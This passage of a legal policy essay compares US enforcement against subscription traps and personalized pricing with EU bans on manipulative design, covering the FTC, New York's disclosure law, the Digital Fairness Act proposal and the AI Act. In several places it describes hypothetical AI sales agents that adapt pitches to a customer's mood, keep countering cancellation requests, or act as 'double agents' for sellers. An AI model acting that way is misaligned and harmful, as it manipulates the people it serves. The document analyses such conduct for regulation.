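Amazon settled on the second day of a trial scheduled to last 30 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The $2.5 billion settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers, according to *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* (Ho, 2025). The FTC estimated that the designs had affected 35 million people, so the customers' share averages about $43 each. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement requires it to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

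The size of the payment makes this case the best evidence that case-by-case enforcement can hurt a very large company. But such penalties are unusual. Another law firm, Willkie (2025), notes that this was only the third ROSCA case in which the FTC had obtained a civil penalty, when the statute was almost fifteen years old. A company considering a checkout page like Amazon's old one would have to weigh the size of the penalty, which could be huge, against the small chance of paying it.

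The FTC has also sued Uber over Uber One, a subscription that offers discounts on rides and deliveries. In its April 2025 complaint, the agency alleged that Uber enrolled people without their consent, exaggerated how much they would save, and made some go through as many as 23 screens and 32 actions to cancel. Uber denied the allegations and said that most people can now cancel in the app in 20 seconds or less. By December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia had joined the lawsuit, but it had not gone to trial.

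### How the click-to-cancel rule fell

The FTC tried to replace some of this case-by-case work by adopting the click-to-cancel rule in October 2024. The rule would have required sellers to get customers' separate consent to automatic renewal and to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. It would also have covered subscriptions sold offline, including by phone, and prohibited misrepresentations about any material part of the sale.

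In July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main requirements, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds. When the FTC proposes a rule that will have an annual effect of more than $100 million on the economy, it must publish a preliminary analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives for public comment. The agency skipped that step because it had estimated that the effect would be below the threshold. A hearing officer later found that it would be above it, and the FTC published an analysis with the final rule, but the court held that this was too late. Gibson Dunn, which represented the industry groups that brought the case, says the decision did not reduce federal scrutiny of subscriptions, because the FTC is pursuing the same practices under ROSCA.

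The FTC began again on March 11, 2026, with the notice *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). It asked whether to amend the surviving 1973 rule, which covers arrangements like book clubs, where a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines. It also asked whether to bring back parts of the vacated rule and which businesses to exempt. Comments closed on April 13. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC can now propose a rule, suggest specific amendments or do nothing further. If it goes ahead, it will have to complete the analysis it skipped last time.

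States are a second source of enforcement. Gibson Dunn reports that California, Colorado, Minnesota and New York have strengthened their automatic renewal laws. States also act together: a clothing company's paid membership program led to a $4.8 million settlement with 34 of them, which they announced in November 2025.

### When an undisclosed price is deceptive

None of these cases involved a company charging people different prices based on their data. The FTC proposed a policy on that practice on August 19, 2026. The agency acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright. It can act only when a particular use is unfair or deceptive, or breaks another law, and it believes hiding the practice will often qualify.

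Under the FTC's analysis, a seller's silence about individualized pricing is deceptive when customers reasonably believe that everyone gets the same price. Shoppers normally assume that the price on a shelf or product page is the same for everyone, but people buying insurance or taking out loans do not, because those prices have always depended on the individual. Ride-hailing passengers also know that prices rise with demand. The same silence could therefore be illegal for a grocery chain and legal for an insurer.

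The FTC considers the omission material because shoppers who know about personalized prices can use private browsing, go to a store with a single price or leave without buying. A company can also mislead people about the reason for a price. A customer who thinks she is getting a loyalty discount has no reason to look elsewhere, even if the seller has raised her price because of what it knows about her disposable income.

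To make a proper disclosure under the proposal, a retailer would tell the customer that the price is personalized, on what basis, and from what types of data. Calling the price "specially selected" for the customer would not be enough. In the FTC's example of a good disclosure, the retailer tells the customer that the price reflects an estimate of her willingness to pay, based on her earlier purchases through the same account.

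That example is an easy one. Li and colleagues studied an email campaign whose model used 113 facts about each customer, and a pricing model could use as many. A complete list would be unreadable, and a phrase like "your activity on our site" would not tell the customer what to change. If an algorithm has learned that people who scroll erratically after midnight will pay more, the company may not know that it is charging them more because they are tired.

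The agency gives seven examples of undisclosed pricing that would raise concerns:

- a food-delivery company that charges more to people it believes are unable or unlikely to leave home
- a grocery chain that charges a delivery customer more for milk because several children live in the household
- a hotel that raises the price for someone traveling to a funeral
- a ride company that charges more to users without a competitor's app on their phones
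- a ride company that charges more for a trip to a medical facility because of an apparent life-threatening emergency
- a retailer that charges a recent crime victim more for home-security cameras
- a retailer that raises its website price for someone who is already in its store or parking lot

In most of these cases, the data show that the customer needs the product badly or has few alternatives. Disclosure helps some of these customers much more than others. The person in the parking lot can compare prices on her phone, but the passenger with a medical emergency will probably take the ride even if the app explains why it costs more. The passenger cannot reasonably avoid the higher price, so it might be unfair with or without a notice. In a footnote, the FTC declines to take a position on whether some personalized pricing is unfair even when the seller fully discloses it.

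The proposal has other gaps. All seven of its examples involve a higher price, but a pharmacy that withholds coupons from loyal customers can produce the same result without raising any price. Random price tests like Instacart's also seem to fall outside the proposal because they don't use personal data, even though shoppers in them are just as wrong to assume that everyone pays the same.

Tying deception to what customers expect creates a deeper problem. If personalized pricing spreads and people get used to it, a seller's silence will mislead fewer of them, and the argument from deception will weaken. The unfairness argument would weaken less, because a customer can know that prices vary in general and still be unable to avoid an increase whose cause the seller conceals.

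The policy is still a proposal, and even a final version would not bind companies. The FTC would still have to prove in each case that a seller broke an existing law. The agency concedes that the extent of personalized pricing is "not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear. On October 28, 2026, it ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and, if they use gig workers, how they set pay. The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

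The orders are part of a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The companies have 45 days from receipt to respond, so their answers are due around mid-December. The earlier surveillance pricing study questioned intermediaries, and *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency now says it learned nothing from that study about actual pricing decisions. Data from companies that set prices themselves should be much more informative.

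### New York's one-sentence warning

Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enacted in 2025, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price with an algorithm must display this sentence next to the price, in capitals: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The penalty for a violation is up to $1,000. The law makes exceptions, including for insurers and for ride companies that use location only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

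The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the state was forcing stores to speak against their own interests. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the following month. The ruling matters for the first view because a disclosure policy cannot work if courts treat compulsory notices as a violation of free speech.

The New York law is easier to enforce than the FTC's proposal because an inspector only has to check for one sentence and doesn't have to establish what shoppers expected. But the sentence contains much less information. It is the same for a customer who gets a discount and one who pays extra, and it does not identify the data the company used. A shopper who sees it on every product may have little choice but to ignore it. Experiments can measure whether reading it changes shoppers' behavior.

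### Advertising systems that find victims for scams

The FTC came closer to regulating prediction itself on September 24, 2026, when it asked for comments on how online platforms optimize advertising. An advertiser typically tells the platform what result it wants, such as clicks or sales, and the platform learns from users' responses which users to show the ad to. If the advertiser is a criminal posing as a bank, the same process finds the people most likely to believe the ad.

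The platform earns money either way. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the FTC's complaint that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". The FTC already has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and it is considering whether to extend that rule to platforms or take some other action. It did not propose specific changes, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026). The comment period ended on November 30, according to PolicyRisk's *Lone Petitioner Urges FTC to Expose AI's Sneaky Customer Profiling* (2026).

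It is hard to decide how much a platform must know before it is responsible for an advertiser's deception. In 2024 the FTC asked for comments on making it illegal for a company to provide goods or services that it knows, or has reason to know, an impersonator is using to harm consumers. An optimization system can deliver a scam advertisement very efficiently before anyone at the platform has looked at it. A strict reading of "reason to know" would require platforms to check who their advertisers are, or to watch for signs such as a burst of complaints from people who clicked.

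This inquiry still concerns fraud, where the message is false and the advertiser is breaking the law. It does not cover a platform that applies the same method to a legitimate retailer's truthful advertisement, even if the method finds customers who are tired or short of money.

### Screens that change with the customer

The FTC's biggest design cases involved screens that were largely the same for everyone. A picture of the Prime checkout page could serve as evidence of what millions of people saw when they enrolled, and a judge could rule on all of those enrollments together. A bandit algorithm may select from dozens of offers and change its selections the next week, so a screenshot shows only what one person saw. The Instacart investigators needed hundreds of shoppers to show that prices varied, and they still could not see from the outside how the company assigned prices to shoppers.

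This problem of proof is serious but not entirely new. Telephone sales pitches have always varied from call to call, and the FTC has brought 175 actions against 575 companies over unwanted or deceptive telemarketing. Investigators can work from scripts, recordings and complaints. An AI sales agent may leave better evidence than a call center, because a company can keep every transcript. The FTC can also compel companies to hand over internal data, which the Instacart investigators could not do.

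The bigger problem is that a personalized pitch may contain nothing false. The online shop's algorithm, for example, learned to show a countdown timer to visitors after midnight. If the offer does not expire when the timer reaches zero, the shop is deceiving people, and it is no defense that an algorithm picked the timer. But if the offer does expire, the timer is accurate, and the FTC would have to argue that the shop misled visitors by not telling them why they were seeing it.

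That argument is weaker for messages than for prices. Shoppers may assume that a price is the same for everyone, but most know that companies target advertising, so a targeted message is less likely to involve a false belief that the shop should have corrected. The reasoning behind the pricing policy is therefore harder to apply to the cable call, where the software adjusts the pitch and the offer while the price of each package stays the same.

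An unfairness claim looks more promising, but the FTC would need evidence of injury. In the example, the timer doubles late-night sales, adding 300 sales per 10,000 visitors. Those sales are not injuries in themselves, since some buyers may be glad the timer prompted them. If buyers who saw the timer asked for refunds much more often than other buyers, the agency would have a far better case.

The shop may already have this evidence. An experiment that measures uplift can also show how many of the extra buyers canceled or complained. But Section 5 doesn't require a seller to run such an experiment or to record why its software chose a message. Without records, a company that avoids looking for harm could be harder to prosecute than one that measures it. PolicyRisk describes a petition from a member of the public that asks the FTC for new rules on automated decisions and record-keeping.

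ROSCA is better suited to systems that change, because the seller owes its duties to every customer. If a seller's software hides the renewal terms only from the people least likely to notice, the seller breaks the law in each of those sales. But suppose a customer types "cancel", and an AI sales agent offers her whatever discount, reminder or question is most likely to make her stay. Each reply may be short and polite, and she may be able to leave at any point by repeating her request. It is unclear how many such replies a court would allow before it decided that cancelling was no longer "simple", as ROSCA requires.

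Remedies are also harder to write. The Amazon settlement could require a clear button for refusing Prime, but if the FTC ordered the online shop to remove its timer, the algorithm might switch to a "last chance" banner that works just as well on tired people. An effective order would have to limit the messages the program may choose from or change what the company rewards it for, so the agency would be regulating the design of the system.

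## Second view: ban manipulative design outright

Supporters of the second view want the law to ban certain sales designs, so that a regulator does not have to show that a design deceived or injured anyone in a particular case. Their best example is a truthful pitch that reaches a customer at a weak moment, which deception law barely covers.

### Calo's argument and the call for red lines

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the best-known version of this argument in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). Sellers have always profited from predictable mistakes, such as reading $9.99 as much less than $10, but a shop could only exploit mistakes that many of its customers shared. Calo argued that a firm selling through a screen can record what each customer does, then look for that person's particular weaknesses and the times when they are strongest. The firm also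 controls everything on the page, he added, and can reach customers through their phones instead of waiting for them to walk in. In one of his examples, a man who is trying to stop snacking gets a text message from a nearby donut shop when he is least likely to resist.

The message may be entirely true, and the man knows it is an advertisement, but he does not know why it came at that moment. Calo thought such practices would cost consumers money and give firms a reason to collect more data about them. They would also reduce people's control over their own choices, which is a harm even if the donuts are cheap.

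In 2014 this was largely a prediction about what firms would do, but campaigners now say it is happening. *A fair digital future at risk* (2025), from the European digital rights network EDRi, describes online environments full of systems that "continuously learn how to keep users engaged, spending, and sharing data". This is an advocate's summary rather than a measurement, but it matches how a contextual bandit works. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, add that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, suing one company leaves its competitors with the same incentive to manipulate customers, which makes a rule that binds them all appealing.

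Calo's article suggested milder measures than a ban: companies would set up boards to review experiments on their customers, as universities do for research on people, and large firms would offer a paid version of their services so that they have less to gain from exploiting users. Calls for bans come more from consumer organizations, above all BEUC, which represents national consumer groups across Europe. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, argues that lawmakers must set "clear redlines" for websites designed to exploit consumers' vulnerabilities.

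If the law lists forbidden designs, a company can check a page against the list before launching it, and a regulator can prove a breach from the page itself. The regulator does not need to show that the customer noticed anything, which matters if the influence is hidden. But a list covers only the tricks that somebody thought to include. Broader wording covers more, but someone has to interpret it in each case. European consumer law has combined a list with broader wording for twenty years.

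### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

In 2005, the EU adopted the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which sets rules that each member state writes into its own law. It covers almost anything a trader does to promote or sell a product to consumers. The explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it a "general safety net".

Under its *general clause*, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of professional diligence, roughly the care and honesty that customers can reasonably expect from a trader, and it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior or be likely to. A practice distorts a consumer's behavior only if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision and so causes her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.

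The second half of that definition describes uplift in legal language. A company that has tested a sales message on a random half of its customers already knows roughly how many of those customers made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The impairment is harder to prove, because a clear table comparing two products can also raise sales while leaving customers better able to decide.

The benchmark is the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It fits software that shows each person something different less well than a poster that everyone walks past, because a pitch that would not sway the average consumer may reach only the people it works on. The directive partly allows for this. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group. The directive also protects groups who are especially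 vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them, but this may not cover people who are merely tired after midnight.

The EU's Court of Justice softened the benchmark in *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian case about a lender that offered loans together with insurance. The court accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. This helps more against designs that exploit a bias most people have than against designs that exploit one person's particular weakness, as with Calo's snacker.

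The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, which is close to Calo's concern. When judging whether a trader used undue influence, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. If a customer tells an AI sales agent that she has just lost her job, and the agent uses her fear to sell her a larger package, a regulator could argue that the company knowingly exploited her misfortune. The company would probably reply that none of its staff knew about her situation, since only the software had processed her message.

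The third part of the directive blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. A countdown timer that resets when it reaches zero is therefore illegal in the EU whether or not it affected anyone. The list does not cover an accurate timer, even if an algorithm shows it only to people who find it hard to resist.

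National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the cases resemble the American ones. In 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, Amazon agreed with the Commission and national authorities to let customers in the EU cancel Prime in two clicks, but paid no fine. American customers had to wait for the FTC's settlement three years later. In July 2025 the French consumer authority fined the fashion retailer Shein €40 million for misleading discounts, after finding that 57 percent of the offers it checked involved no price cut. A pan-European consumer group also filed a complaint against Shein that year. Mondaq's *Consumer Protection in the Age of AI Personalization and Dark Patterns* describes the complaint as directed at countdown timers, persistent pop-ups and game-like notifications. This complaint is closer to the second view than the French case, which concerned false discounts,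 because a pop-up can wear people down without telling them anything untrue.

### Article 25 and the fine against X

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, contains a much broader ban. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not mention the average consumer or professional diligence.

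Two limits keep the broad ban from applying to most selling. It binds only online platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish what their users post, so it doesn't cover a retailer that sells only its own goods. Its second paragraph also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. Since the directive covers nearly everything a trader does to sell to consumers, this excludes most cases in which a platform is trying to sell something. The ban therefore applies mainly to other kinds of manipulation, and sales remain subject to the older and more demanding test.

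The Commission's first fine under the act illustrates this. On December 5, 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because of X's blue checkmark. The checkmark had once meant that the company had verified who was behind an account. X later sold it to anyone willing to pay, and the Commission found that this design deceived users about which accounts were genuine. The fine also covered failings in X's public archive of advertisements and in researchers' access to its data. A false signal that looks the same to every user is about as easy to prove as an interface case can be. The decision does not settle how Article 25 would apply to a design that is truthful and differs from person to person.

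For shopping platforms, the Commission has used other parts of the act. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against Shein that cover, among other things, the points and rewards the app gives customers for using it. The proceedings rest largely on very large platforms' duty to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so the Commission can examine how Shein handled a risk without first classifying each feature as manipulative.

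### The proposed ban on deceptive design

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close much of this gap. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal and can change or reject any part of it.

The act would repeal the 2005 directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would add a chapter with nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Because it would keep the old rules, the act would also cover offline selling. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider the act's title a misnomer for that reason.

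Article 10 repeats Article 25 almost word for word and applies it to every trader with an online interface. It prohibits interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. A breach would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

The general ban would come with a blacklist of designs. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the full list of forbidden practices has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. The dark patterns include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also mentions pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

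The Commission could add designs to the list by *delegated act*, which lets it update details of a law without new legislation. Until now only the legislature could change the blacklist. This power would help against a bandit algorithm that replaces a forbidden design with a new one, although the Commission would still be slower than the algorithm. But the EU treaties do not allow the legislature to delegate the essential elements of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects arguments over whether an outright prohibition is an essential element.

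Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but think it is too narrow because it covers only digital practices. They would let the Commission update the whole blacklist. The cable call supports their point. The software is digital, but the customer is on the telephone and may never see an online interface, so the Commission might not be able to use the faster procedure to ban the technique by name.

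Two provisions make the ban harder to evade. Article 29 prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. The general wording of Article 10 covers designs that nobody has listed yet. The online shop's truthful timer could fall under Article 10 if a regulator showed that the shop's system selected tired visitors to see it.

Such a case would depend on the meaning of "manipulate". If it means hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues think, the shop could defend itself by telling visitors how it chooses what to show them. If it means careless influence, as Klenk thinks, that disclosure would not be a defense. A court could instead ask only whether the design distorts economic behavior, but that would bring back the problem of proving impairment.

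Broad wording could also make enforcement unpredictable. BEUC cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97 percent of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. BEUC treats the figure as evidence that the rules are too weak, and it may be. It could also mean that the study's definition included designs that do very little harm. If almost every company is breaking a rule, the authorities have to choose which ones to pursue, and companies lose the certainty that a ban was supposed to give them. This is less of a problem for the ten listed designs than for the general clause.

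### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(3) of the proposal rewrites the directive's vulnerability test. It replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds serious misfortune or other grave circumstances that impair a person's judgment. The addition comes from the directive's rules on aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues read the change as recognizing that vulnerability can result from a person's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category such as the elderly.

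The new wording is broader. It easily covers a healthy 40-year-old who has just lost a job or a parent, who would have been hard to fit into the old wording. But the circumstance must be grave, which excludes the snacker outside the donut shop and the shopper who is up too late. Calo's argument was mostly about ordinary people at ordinary low points, and the new test seems to give most of them no added protection.

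Some critics would abandon the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC asked for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects that anyone can be vulnerable online. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on platform law, proposed treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence, so that the trader's behavior would matter more than the customer's characteristics. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that the EU proposal still uses both categories in places, and that the Danish member of parliament Christel Schaldemose objected that most people can be cheated online.

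The critics have a point, but if everyone is vulnerable all the time, the word "vulnerable" no longer helps a court distinguish a retailer that raises its prices for the bereaved from one that sends a coupon on payday. The DSA Observatory's version avoids part of this difficulty because its test is whether the trader exploited a weakness. It would still need to specify which weaknesses count, since nearly all advertising appeals to one.

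### Advertisements and prices based on profiles

Article 12 would ban two kinds of advertising based on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Traders could not show such ads to a person they know "with reasonable certainty" is a minor, or base them on profiles that use the sensitive categories of data listed in EU privacy law, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar rules on online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders.

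Sensitive data only partly overlaps with the data that reveals when a customer is vulnerable. If a shop infers depression from a customer's purchases, it is arguably using health data. But it could also learn that she spends more when she scrolls erratically, which may identify the same vulnerable moments even though scrolling behavior is not on any list of sensitive data.

The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that accompanies a proposal, went further and included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this ban does not appear in Article 12. It would have been the provision closest to Calo's argument, and without it, the donut shop's text message would have to fall under one of the general clauses. According to Ströbele Romero, a Commission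 official told journalists that personalized advertising remains a "lawful business model". That position is coherent but does not explain the omission, since a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would still have allowed most personalized advertising.

Article 13 would prohibit a trader from using a profile to personalize someone's price in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor or vulnerable. The ban would add to an EU rule that, since 2022, has required online sellers to tell all customers when an automated system has personalized a price, much as New York now does.

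Several of the FTC's examples would have different outcomes under this rule. A hotel that charges more to someone traveling to a funeral would violate it even if the hotel disclosed the practice, and a ride company that raises the fare for a medical emergency probably would too. Disclosure helps these customers least. A retailer that raises its website price for someone standing in its parking lot could continue as long as it told her, because being in a parking lot does not make her vulnerable.

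### The "reasonable certainty" threshold

Under both articles, traders do not have to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that this rule and the certainty threshold together make the prohibitions narrower than the headlines suggest.

The threshold is poorly suited to prediction software, which rarely produces certainty about individuals. Suppose a retailer has 100,000 customers, of whom 5,000 have recently suffered a serious misfortune. Its model identifies 10,000 customers who will tolerate a higher price, including 4,000 of those 5,000. The retailer charges all 10,000 an extra €5.

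| | Everyone | Charged more | Not charged more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Recently suffered a misfortune | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Share | 5% | 40% | about 1% |

Four out of five vulnerable customers get the higher price. Yet any one person who pays it has only a 40 percent chance of being vulnerable, well short of reasonable certainty. The retailer may never have calculated that figure, and the proposal gives it no reason to. A company that investigates is worse off, because it may gain the knowledge that makes it liable.

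A defender of the threshold can reply that making traders liable for vulnerabilities they did not know about would lead cautious ones to ask customers about their health, debts and bereavements, or to buy the data from brokers. Age-based rules raise a similar problem. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi told Ströbele Romero that rules for minors alone would spread age checks to more places, and argued that practices harmful to everyone should be illegal for everyone. A general ban would need no extra data, but applied to prices it would have to define the harm precisely or prohibit some personalization that benefits customers, such as discounts for people on low incomes.

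A regulator could partly avoid the threshold by using the general clause. Under the 2005 directive, a court asks what a trader could reasonably have foreseen about a group, and the Commission says it is carrying over the substance of the clause. A regulator with access to the retailer's records could argue that the effect on bereaved customers was foreseeable even though no individual's situation was certain. It would then have to prove the clause's other conditions, which Article 13 was meant to make unnecessary.

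### Subscriptions, off switches and AI agents

For subscriptions, the proposal is more specific than ROSCA, the American statute that requires a "simple" way to cancel without saying much about what that means. Stanciuc reports that a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted, and that every online subscription would need a termination button. If the cable company sold its free month on a website, the service would end after that month unless the customer accepted a paid plan. The button would also help a customer whose AI sales agent keeps answering "cancel" with new offers, because she could cancel without persuading the agent.

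Other parts of the proposal rely on customers to protect themselves. Adults could turn off features that encourage compulsive use or spending. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) gives persistent prompts as an example. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the file for the Greens in parliament, predicted that this option would become another "cookie banner" that people click away. Several members want such features off by default. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen answered that many adults like them. "For adults, we want choice and transparency," she said, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Here the Commission is closer to the first view than to the second.

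The proposal's rules on AI agents mostly concern software that buys. Dolejš describes Articles 26 and 27, which cover automated systems that can make decisions with legal effect on a consumer's behalf. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so simple rule-based shopping tools may fall under it, and a system stays covered even if its user approves every purchase. The first time someone uses such a buyer's agent, she would have to choose one of three settings:

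- she confirms every contract the agent proposes
- she confirms only certain contracts, for example those above a maximum price
- the agent concludes contracts without asking her

She could change the setting at any time. Before asking for her approval, the agent would have to show her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. He says a duty to inform users is meant to keep the agents from becoming "double agents" that serve a seller while appearing to serve the buyer.

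Under the simpler rule for customer-service chatbots, companies could keep using them but would have to let existing customers reach a human if the chatbot can't solve their problem, The Brussels Times reports. That would help someone with a billing dispute, but it would do much less for someone who is enjoying a chat with an AI sales agent and doesn't know it is adapting to her mood.

The proposal would therefore have to regulate the seller's side of the conversation mainly through its general provisions. A sales chat on a website is probably part of an online interface, so Article 10 could apply to it. The blacklist is harder to apply because its entries describe things a designer puts on a screen. An agent that writes a new reply each time can suggest that only a foolish person would refuse, and a regulator would have to find that sentence among millions of transcripts and decide whether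 it counts as presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well against AI agents and personalized prices.

### Fines and the objection from industry

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, opposed new prohibitions before the Commission published its text. "There is no absence of rules," it told the Commission, arguing that the real problem was uneven enforcement (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025). It also warned that making companies prove their innocence would push them into defensive over-compliance.

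The record gives the association some support. False discounts and fake deadlines have been illegal in the EU since the directive took effect, but they are still common enough that France fined Shein €40 million. Adding to the blacklist will not stop a company that already ignores it. The argument is weaker for truthful but exploitative targeting, because the problem there is the rules themselves. The Commission's review of EU consumer law partly supports both sides, since it found that the existing directives were still necessary but left gaps and legal uncertainty.

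The proposal is also meant to fix enforcement, which is a large part of why it would replace a directive with a regulation. The Commission wants to investigate the biggest cross-border cases itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly. It could then fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with Amazon's 2024 sales of $638 billion, the maximum would be about $38 billion, or about fifteen times what Amazon paid to settle the Prime case in the United States. Actual fines would probably be far lower, as the one against X was. National authorities would keep their own powers, with maximum fines of at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned.

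According to EUbusiness, the Commission expects the package to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. BEUC puts the yearly financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more, about €18 each. Neither figure isolates the harm from tailoring a pitch to the person, so both are better evidence about subscription traps and hidden fees than about the practices that worried Calo.

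The law firm Goodwin (2025), writing a year before the proposal appeared, estimated that the act could enter into force by late 2027. Its rules would apply twelve months later, so on Goodwin's timetable companies would have until late 2028 to comply.

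## The EU AI Act's rules on manipulation and emotion recognition

The Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal, but the EU already bans some manipulative AI. Article 5 of the AI Act took effect on February 2, 2025, and two of its prohibitions could apply to selling. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating either prohibition.

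The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it reads these provisions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the provisions authoritatively. In paragraph 57, the Commission argues that authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. That advice matters for sales software, which tends to produce borderline cases.

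### The conditions in Article 5(1)(a)

Besides the supply or use of an AI system, a regulator would have to establish four things:

- the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique
- the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior
- it does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made
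- the result causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to

The European Commission adds in paragraph 61 that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm.

Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice, which are rare in selling. The Commission's examples in paragraph 65 also include altering a user's sense of time in a way that makes them impatient, which is closer to what a countdown timer does. Manipulative techniques are a broader category and, under paragraph 67, typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make a person easier to influence. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses an individual's personal data to write highly persuasive messages.

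The European Commission says in paragraph 69 that the prohibition can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they improve its score. The online shop therefore could not defend its midnight timer by saying that nobody had decided to target tired people. In the same paragraph, the Commission excuses manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The shop would have trouble using that excuse, because its algorithm chose the timer for its effect on late-night visitors.

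For the second condition, the Commission borrows from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A regulator has to prove only that the technique is likely to change behavior, not that it has changed anyone's. The usual test is the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets. But paragraph 81 solves consumer law's problem with Calo's snacker by letting an authority consider the effect on a specific individual when the manipulation is so closely tailored that an average is of little use.

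The third condition is harder to assess. According to paragraph 79, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's own behavior. The cable customer knows nothing about how the system might affect her. But paragraph 78 requires that her ability to decide be substantially reduced, and she still knows what the package contains, what it costs and that she can hang up. A regulator and the cable company could reasonably disagree about whether the missing knowledge reduces that ability substantially.

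### Where lawful persuasion ends

The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. In paragraph 133, the European Commission applies this to advertisements that AI personalizes to users' preferences. It says these are not inherently manipulative unless they use a forbidden kind of technique or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways.

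Paragraphs 127 to 131 set out the general test for distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. In persuasion, the company discloses what the system is for and how it works, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to weigh it. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A person's consent and the company's compliance with other laws, especially data protection law, count in the company's favor.

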